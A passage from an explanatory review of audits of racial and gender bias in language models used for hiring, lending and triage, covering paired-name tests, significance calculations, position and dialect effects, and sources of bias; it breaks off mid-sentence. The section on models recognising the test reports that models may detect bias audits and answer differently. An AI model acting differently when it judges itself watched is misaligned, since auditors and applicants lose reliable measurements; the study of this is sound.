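The comparisons that combine race and gender are harder to interpret. The models favored white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests. But they favored Black women's names over Black men's in 66.7% of tests and the reverse in 14.8%, and white women's names over white men's in 25.9% and the reverse in 18.5%. Women were therefore favored more often than men within each race, although men were favored more often overall. These results need not agree, because each comparison took the top 10% of a different pool, but the mismatch makes the overall figure for gender less convincing.

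The race result depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black names, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed: Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. At least some of the apparent preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for common names, which would still disadvantage Black applicants with rare names but would call for a different remedy.

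In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. For each application, they gave the models the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a written summary and a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

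The researchers first compared the recommendations that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave to the real applicants. At the highest cutoff, women, Black applicants and Hispanic applicants passed more often than men and white applicants, although the estimates were imprecise. This could have meant that the model favoured the groups that passed more often or that they were better candidates. To find out which, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, changing names, pronouns and other direct signs of identity.

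The researchers ran these versions through eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and generally to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. The racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. Further tests on GPT-3.5 produced the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines. Since the Texas district was racially diverse, they also substituted the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and the pattern remained. The 2025 version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggests that the cause is post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences.

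In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, then assigned names at random. Résumés with women's names scored 0.45 points higher on average than those with men's names. Compared with résumés given white men's names, those given Black women's names scored 0.38 points higher, white women's 0.22 higher and Black men's 0.30 lower.

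Averaging over gender would have hidden most of the penalty for Black men. Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's advantage largely offset Black men's disadvantage. The later published version covered five models, according to the researchers' VoxDev article *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

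### An audit of fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) carried out a larger audit modelled on the experiment by Kline and colleagues. They sampled real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, choosing companies to match those in the human study. For each of 6,006 postings, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. To test the effect of gender, they compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs.

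The prompt told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and decide whether the applicant should get a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". Each prompt described one applicant and gave the company, job title, location and date of the posting. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always chose its most probable answer. They tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, though they report no gender result for Grok-4.1-fast.

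In the table, a positive gap favours white names over Black names, or male names over female names. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of Black–white pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Model | "Yes" answers, race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs with different answers, race test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
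| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 | 8.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | – | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
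| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names and men. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant race gap. Of the twelve with gender results, ten significantly favoured women and none significantly favoured men.

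#### Working the significance test

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes/no answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the applicant with the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443. The other 22,628 pairs got the same answer twice, so they don't show which group the model favoured. The gap between the two groups' "yes" rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

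If the model favoured neither group, a pair with different answers would be equally likely to go either way, and each count would be close to 698. The test statistic measures how far the counts are from that even split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

The −1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. If a model had no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 10.83 only 0.1% of the time, so 185.6 is far too large to be explained by chance. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 871 and 904, which gives (33 − 1)²/1,775 ≈ 0.58, well within the range expected by chance.

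McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each job posting. To allow for this, the researchers also drew 2,000 random samples of whole postings and recalculated the gap in each, which hardly changed their conclusions. They also ran fourteen tests, and about one in twenty will look significant by chance even if no model has a preference. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this, the race gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast and the gender gap for Gemma-4-31B are no longer significant. Seven models still significantly favoured Black names, and nine favoured women.

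#### How far the reversal can be trusted

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, which they too attribute to post-training. Their evidence that recent models seldom favour white or male names in this test is strong, since it covers thirteen models from eight developers, but their evidence about older models is much weaker because it comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone. Claude 2 and Claude Instant, which also date from 2023, were among the models that rated women and minority applicants higher in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 itself scored women above men, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Some of the apparent change since 2023 may therefore come from differences between the tests.

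The paper also reports that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and takes this as a sign of a common cause. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the pattern does not hold among the later models. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap and a modest gender gap.

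The paper says GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded a gap of 1.6 percentage points among human employers, but Kline and colleagues report a human gap of 2.1 points, which the model matched. The match is partly a coincidence of measuring in percentage points, because employers contacted about 24% of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%. The model screened out so few applicants that its gap is clearer in the rejection rates, which were about 8% for applicants with white names and 10% for those with Black names.

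The set-up also differed from careful screening. The models received a job title but no description of the work, so they had little basis for judging whether an applicant was suitable. They had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 family, though an employer might well leave it on. GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference given that the postings and prompt were the same. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, and many are small or inexpensive versions, so the results may not apply to the most capable models now available.

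*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer audit that also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Keita and colleagues created a male and a female version of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary in the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

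Those versions differed in wording as well as name. Men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and women's contained words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave 300 résumés the same wording in both versions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both this audit and the one by Gao and colleagues, approved women more often for a phone screen but estimated higher salaries for the male versions.

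Some audits find no significant difference when the name changes. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

### When a small gap matters

Most of these gaps are small next to the effect Bertrand and Mullainathan found. Their callback rates of 6.45% and 9.65% give an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The ratio for GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is about 0.98. The only gap in the table that would fall below the threshold is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap, with approval rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women and a ratio of 0.79.

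Even a small gap can affect many people when a screener handles many applications. With GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap, applicants with Black names would get about 21,000 fewer phone screens in every million applications. In An and colleagues' results, about 35% of applicants would pass if employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80. A Black woman's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar white man's, a white woman's 1.4 points higher and a Black man's 1.4 points lower. In the VoxDev article, the researchers estimate that gaps of this size could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 white women and 150,000 Black men in the US, even if employers used the tools only for entry-level jobs. That is an upper-end scenario because it applies one model and one cutoff across the labour market.

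The impact ratio depends on both the cutoff and the average difference in scores. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that women average a tenth of a standard deviation higher. If half the men pass, 54% of the women will pass, and the impact ratio for men is 0.93. If the employer raises the cutoff so that only 5% of the men pass, 6.1% of the women will pass and the ratio drops to 0.82. If only 1% of the men pass, the ratio is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the scores haven't changed.

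Human employers also differ in whom they favour, as Kline and colleagues found for gender, so an applicant who loses out at one company may do better at another. If many companies used the same model with the same prompt, the applicant would face the same preference at each of them.

A name can change individual answers even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race gap, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences in each direction almost cancelled out, but that doesn't help the applicants who got the worse answer. Race may not explain all of the differences, because two white names might also get different answers, and hosted models can vary slightly from run to run even at a temperature of zero. Keita and colleagues repeated prompts to measure this run-to-run variation, but Gao and colleagues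 report no such check.

The same reasoning applies to gaps that favour Black applicants or women. Such gaps would not reliably offset discrimination by human recruiters, who contacted Black applicants less often in both field experiments. Kline and colleagues found that this discrimination was concentrated in particular companies, whereas a model would apply its preference at every company that used it, including those where recruiters already treated applicants alike. Their experiment also found no average disadvantage for women. Gao and colleagues conclude that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. When they tested Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of applicants with identical qualifications, the model approved only the applicant with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the applicant with the white name in 1,460.

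## Why do audits of language models in hiring disagree?

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Gao and colleagues report a reversal between model generations, but that cannot explain why two audits of GPT-3.5, nominally one model, disagreed about which gender it favoured.

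The audits differ in whether the model is given one applicant or several, what output it must produce, how the application reveals the applicant's demographic group, and what the job advertisement says. Comparing audits rarely shows which of these choices matters, because most pairs differ in several at once. The more informative studies change one choice and hold the others fixed.

### Judging applicants alone or side by side

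Lukk had 14 models judge 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Asian claimants 0.05 points more. When they ranked several appeals together, the advantage for Black claimants disappeared, and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white claimants. These gaps are tiny, but the one for Asian names changed direction between rating and ranking.

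This can't fully explain the older disagreement, because six of the eight audits on Lukk's list showed models one application at a time, and those six still split two against four.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers paired each of 12 unnamed profiles per domain with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes/no decision, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality, and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

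The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and of women with men, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction. A test that was too insensitive would give the same result, so the researchers also measured how large a gap theirs could have missed.

First, they added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method would therefore have detected a moderate bias, but the gaps in dispute are about as small as the two it couldn't confirm.

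The second check was an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap large enough to matter, which the researcher has to specify beforehand. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as their limits: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. Their first estimate for Black applicants in the hiring rankings was too imprecise, so they collected four times as many new rankings. The combined estimate was a Black advantage of 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a 90% interval of

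0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to 0.052.

Both ends of the interval lie within 0.067 of zero, so a gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely in either direction. Because the researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, as they disclose, this evidence is somewhat weaker than a test planned from the start.

The absence of an effect is less clear in the hiring ratings. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher, about half of Lukk's figure, and four of the five models rated them higher. The interval extends to 0.084, so the equivalence test narrowly rules out an advantage of 0.090 points, but a small advantage remains plausible.

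In the lending and triage rankings, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty the size of Lukk's. Allowing ties may also have hidden preferences that a forced ranking would reveal. The main estimates average over five models, one of which, Qwen3.5-397B, approved Black names about one percentage point more often in Gao and colleagues' audit. A one-point gap in one of the five models would move the average by only 0.2 points, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.47 points or more in hiring decisions, so the two audits are compatible.

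### The order of the candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) made 22 models choose the better qualified of two candidates for a job. Each model received a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

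They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Each gender came first equally often, so the two averages are enough to work out the rest. If a is the chance that the model chooses the woman when she comes first, and b the chance when she comes second, then

(a + b)/2 = 0.569 and (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.635,

which gives a ≈ 0.70 and b ≈ 0.43. An auditor who always listed the woman first would report that models choose women 70% of the time. One who always listed the man first would report that they choose men 57% of the time.

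Rozado also had the models score each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women's CVs scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant for any single model. If scores followed a bell curve with that gap, the woman would score higher in about 52.5% of pairs, compared with the 56.9% in which the models chose her in the direct comparison. Comparing candidates side by side therefore seems to have increased the preference for women. Rozado's CVs were closely matched and written by language models, so a name or position could decide the outcome more easily than in a typical applicant pool.

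Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller position effect among applications that differed in quality. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places out of four, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. These estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more, but it mattered about as much as any signal of race or gender.

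### Salaries and callbacks

Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for male versions of résumés, while in other audits models call back more women. These results may not conflict, because the male and female versions in the salary study differed in their descriptions as well as their names. For example, one man was a "technical lead" and the matching woman a "people manager".

To separate the two, the researchers took 300 résumés and made four versions of each, combining a male or female name line (name, title and pronouns) with male- or female-coded descriptions. Write S(m, f) for the salary with a male name line and female-coded descriptions, and so on. Then

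- name effect = ½ [S(m, m) − S(f, m) + S(m, f) − S(f, f)]
- description effect = ½ [S(m, m) − S(m, f) + S(f, m) − S(f, f)]

The two effects add up to S(m, m) − S(f, f), the gap between the original male and female versions. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions, with each model acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. An asterisk marks a name effect that was not statistically significant.

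| Model | Role | Name effect | Description effect | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Regular | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Regular | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Regular | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Regular | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama | Senior | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
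| Mistral | Senior | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

GPT-4o-mini is the model that approved women more often in Gao and colleagues' audit. Its salary gap comes entirely from the descriptions, and the name line, if anything, lowered its estimates for men. Gao and colleagues changed only names, so the two results do not conflict.

For the other models, the results may differ because the audits asked different questions. A salary estimate predicts what someone would be paid, so a model could have learned that women earn less and still be more willing to interview them. Lukk describes an audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which the same two models preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned women lower salaries. Both results could harm someone, and an employer who checked only callbacks would miss the harm to women's pay.

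The description effect is harder to interpret as gender bias. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase such as "business leader" can be professionally relevant, and a model has some reason to associate it with higher pay. That association would still disadvantage women if they describe equivalent work more modestly than men do.

### Names, dialect and class

Most of these audits signal race through names. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used dialect instead. Its method, *matched guise probing*, adapts an experiment from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave a model a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up", or its Standard American English equivalent, and measured the probability the model assigned to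 various descriptions and occupations for the speaker.

Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that they associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs least associated with the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those most associated with it included cook and guard. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, but their strongest associations with the dialect alone were all negative. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not fully explain the results.

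The pattern persists in later models. Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both names and dialect in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Replacing a white name with a Black one in a short biography raised the share of answers that called the person hireable in every model, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Rewriting self-introductions in African American English lowered the share in every model, by 30.5 points on average. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that these models favour Black applicants.

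The two figures come from different texts, and the dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the difference between the figures is uncertain. Few people write a résumé in dialect, but dialect could appear in chat interviews, recorded answers or social media posts. Some employers would argue that standard written English is relevant to certain jobs, but that would hardly justify a penalty for every job.

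Dialect bias also depends on the format. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the wording of 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between dialects were larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. Stating which dialect each tweet used often made the side-by-side gaps larger still. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but naming a dialect is different from asking about African Americans as a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as signals of the same groups, and finds that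 they lead to inconsistent conclusions.

The social class that a name suggests complicates audits of models too. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibaltu and colleagues (2026) asked four models what they inferred from the names in their audit. All four recognised the intended race every time. One model also read 93% of the Black names as lower status, compared with 56% for human raters and none for Qwen. If two models treat Black names differently, they may differ in their response to race or in whether they read the names as a sign of class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that finding such an association in a model is not enough to show that it affects the model's decisions.

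In a study by Keita and colleagues, models correctly identified the race or ethnicity signaled by Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions of a résumé at least 98.5% of the time. They did so for white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing "Black" and "white" résumés may therefore partly mean comparing a clear racial signal with no signal.

### The wording of the job advertisement

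Auditors usually vary the applicant and keep the job advertisement the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied both. They asked six small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate whose profile explicitly stated their gender or race.

When advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85, but when they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. An auditor who used only one set of advertisements could therefore report a gender gap in the opposite direction from an auditor who used only the other.

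Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasise that the change in wording significantly affected women's scores but not men's. That doesn't establish that the two effects differ, which would need a direct test. The advertisements were also for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. Most of the effect remained when the job titles were hidden, though the descriptions may still have revealed the kind of job.

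For race, the paper compared two versions of each advertisement under the same job title. One welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates averaged 8.45 with the inclusive version and 6.25 with the exclusionary one, while white candidates averaged 7.16 and 6.16. The paper describes this as a penalty for candidates who aren't white, and their scores did fall further. But white candidates had the lowest average under both versions. In this test, the exclusionary wording removed most of the advantage that Black candidates had under the inclusive wording.

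The result changed again when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest. With the exclusionary wording, white personas gave an average rating of 7.42 and Black personas 6.88. An explicit racial label next to a sentence welcoming underrepresented applicants is almost an instruction, so larger models that see only a name might react less.

### When the model recognises the test

Four identical applications under four different names, shown to a model together, are an obvious sign of a bias test. In Lukk's study, the models also had to divide $10,000 among the claimants. The typical model divided the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, but only 2% of the time when they also told different stories. The average racial gap grew from $36 to $121 with the different stories.

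Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit, or that the prompts may have resembled bias tests from their training. He also allows for the simpler explanation that equal shares are the right answer when nothing relevant differs.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a control, with sets of applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of these too, so a tie between racial groups doesn't necessarily hide a racial preference. But when asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood sets as fairness or bias tests, the same share as for the racial sets. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models tied applications because they recognised a test or because they treat identical applications alike.

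It is difficult to measure whether a model recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised racial comparisons, but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial comparison. When the models had to answer in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, and none of the single applications. Models may therefore be less likely to recognise audits that show one application at a time, although they might recognise a test without mentioning it.

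### What a sound audit needs

An employer should test the format it will use, or both formats if its software scores and ranks applicants. When a model compares candidates, each group should appear equally often in each position. The prompt should also be realistic, because Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared once the prompt included realistic context. Deliberately adding gaps to the test data then shows whether the method could have found a bias large enough to matter.

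Each group's names must also appear on the same applications, which is easy to get wrong in a subsample. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating prompt and reran part of the hiring test, applications with Black names averaged 3.01, compared with 3.43 for those with white names. The gap arose because their schedule for assigning names had tied certain groups to certain applications. The applications that now carried Black names had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers reassigned the names evenly, the gap disappeared.

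The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Suppose an auditor submits each application under two names and wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in approval rates, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If q is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, and δ is the gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / δ².

In Gao and colleagues' race test, q was about 6% for several models, so detecting a gap of one percentage point would take 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 4,700 pairs. Detecting a gap of half a point would take four times as many. The test used 24,024 pairs, enough to detect gaps of about 0.44 points.

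The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who reached 4,700 pairs by running a dozen résumés under hundreds of names would have a precise answer for those résumés, but would need many more résumés to know whether it held for other applicants.

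## Does the bias come from pretraining, from task data or from later training?

Gaebler et al. and Gao et al. both attribute the preference for women and Black applicants to post-training. A model could also acquire a bias from pretraining or task data, and each of these three sources would produce different evidence.

In pretraining, a model learns from general text, where "nurse" often appears near "she". If the bias comes from pretraining, the *base model* (a pretrained model with no further training) should already show it, and the bias should follow familiar stereotypes. Weakening those stereotypes in the base model should then reduce bias in any classifier built on it.

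Task data are the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. If the bias comes from them, a classifier's errors should reflect the make-up of the examples, and a network trained on them without pretraining should make much the same errors. A model that is only prompted has no task data, so its bias must come from elsewhere.

If the bias comes from post-training, the base and post-trained versions of a model should behave differently, and the bias could even be the opposite of the stereotype.

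### Associations in word embeddings

The early evidence on pretraining came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words with two keys, and they are faster when the categories sharing a key, such as flowers and pleasant words, already seem to them to belong together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with the similarity between word embeddings. Their *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) needs four lists of words, for example men's names X, women's names Y, career words A and family words B. For each name w,

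s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

Suppose a man's name has an average similarity of 0.30 with career words and 0.20 with family words, so s is 0.10. If a woman's name has average similarities of 0.20 and 0.35, s is −0.15, and the difference contributes to a positive d. Because d is relative, it would also be positive if both sets of names were closer to family words than to career words, as long as the women's names were more so.

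The embeddings associated flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in an experiment on 32 people. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures variation among words and the second variation in reaction times, but the embeddings had clearly learned the association from text alone.

Many researchers then used WEAT to judge whether embeddings would make an application biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this practice on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less stereotyped, built each version into a program, and compared each version's WEAT score with the program's error gaps. Some programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and others worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference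 resolution).

No correlation held across tasks and conditions. For coreference, the error gap rose moderately with WEAT with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, the gap depended on the embedding in a way that WEAT did not predict. With unmodified fastText embeddings, precision (the share of flagged posts that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

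One possible reason is that the WEAT word lists and the application tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even in coreference, a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, remained when the WEAT score was zero.

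Results for pretrained language models also depend on the measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models on the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and found that some measures of internal bias correlated strongly with the resulting gaps and others much less. Five models are too few to settle which measures work. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated an internal measure that had correlated strongly with classifier bias, using a different set of sentences, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

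### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues tested what they call the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They intervened on the pretrained model because a correlation between its bias and the classifier's could not show that bias passed from one to the other. Both may have learned from similar text.

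They used RoBERTa and the scrubbed biographies. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities the model gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", after adjusting for how likely each pronoun was when the occupation was hidden. They then altered the model by adding random noise to its embeddings, removing a "bias direction" from them with a published debiasing method, or replacing all its learned weights with random ones, which undoes pretraining. Finally, they fine-tuned each version and measured the TPR gaps.

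The gender gaps barely changed without pretraining. Across occupations, a network with no pretraining had gaps that correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, although it was less accurate (80.4% against 86.3%). After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography originally used "he" as one whose biography originally used "she".

The pretrained model's bias and the classifier's bias had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations. To explain this correlation, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression with the pretrained bias and the share of women in each occupation's training biographies as predictors. A 10% increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. A large reduction in pretrained bias, equal to the one debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a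 change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

This suggests that the bias comes from the task data, but not from the gender balance alone. When the researchers balanced the numbers of women and men within occupations, the pattern of gaps stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Their explanation is that discarding biographies changes the counts but not the sentences in which the words occur. The share of women may therefore be a proxy for something else in the biographies, such as differences in the work they describe.

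Pretraining mattered more in toxicity classification, where the training comments mention some groups disproportionately in insults. Steed and colleagues deleted all mentions of identity terms from the training comments and compared each model's pattern of bias before and after. The correlation was 0.09 for a network without pretraining and 0.93 for pretrained RoBERTa. RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which the researchers suspect it learned from pejorative uses on the web. A classifier can therefore keep bias from pretraining even after its task data is cleaned.

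Baksi and colleagues repeated much of this with BERT in 2024 and also found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the pretrained model did. When they removed 75 gender-related words, the gaps shrank in the pretrained classifier but nearly disappeared in a network with no pretraining. This would be expected if pretraining had taught BERT other clues to gender.

Some ways of reducing bias before fine-tuning can work. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a model with an explicit goal of reducing bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again on a new task without that goal. The new classifiers were less biased. These results may differ from those of Steed and colleagues because this method retrains the whole model, while the debiasing they tested only subtracts a direction from the embeddings.

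### Models that pass tests of explicit bias

Prompted models are not fine-tuned on task data, so pretraining could affect their output more directly. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models and some of the post-trained ones favoured the group called "we" and disparaged outsiders.

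Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for stereotypes that survive post-training. They started with GPT-4, which did well on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to say which of two people had done something, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a version of the association test that needs no access to embeddings. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two group labels beside each. If N(girl, arts) is the number of arts and humanities words labelled "girl", and so on, the score is

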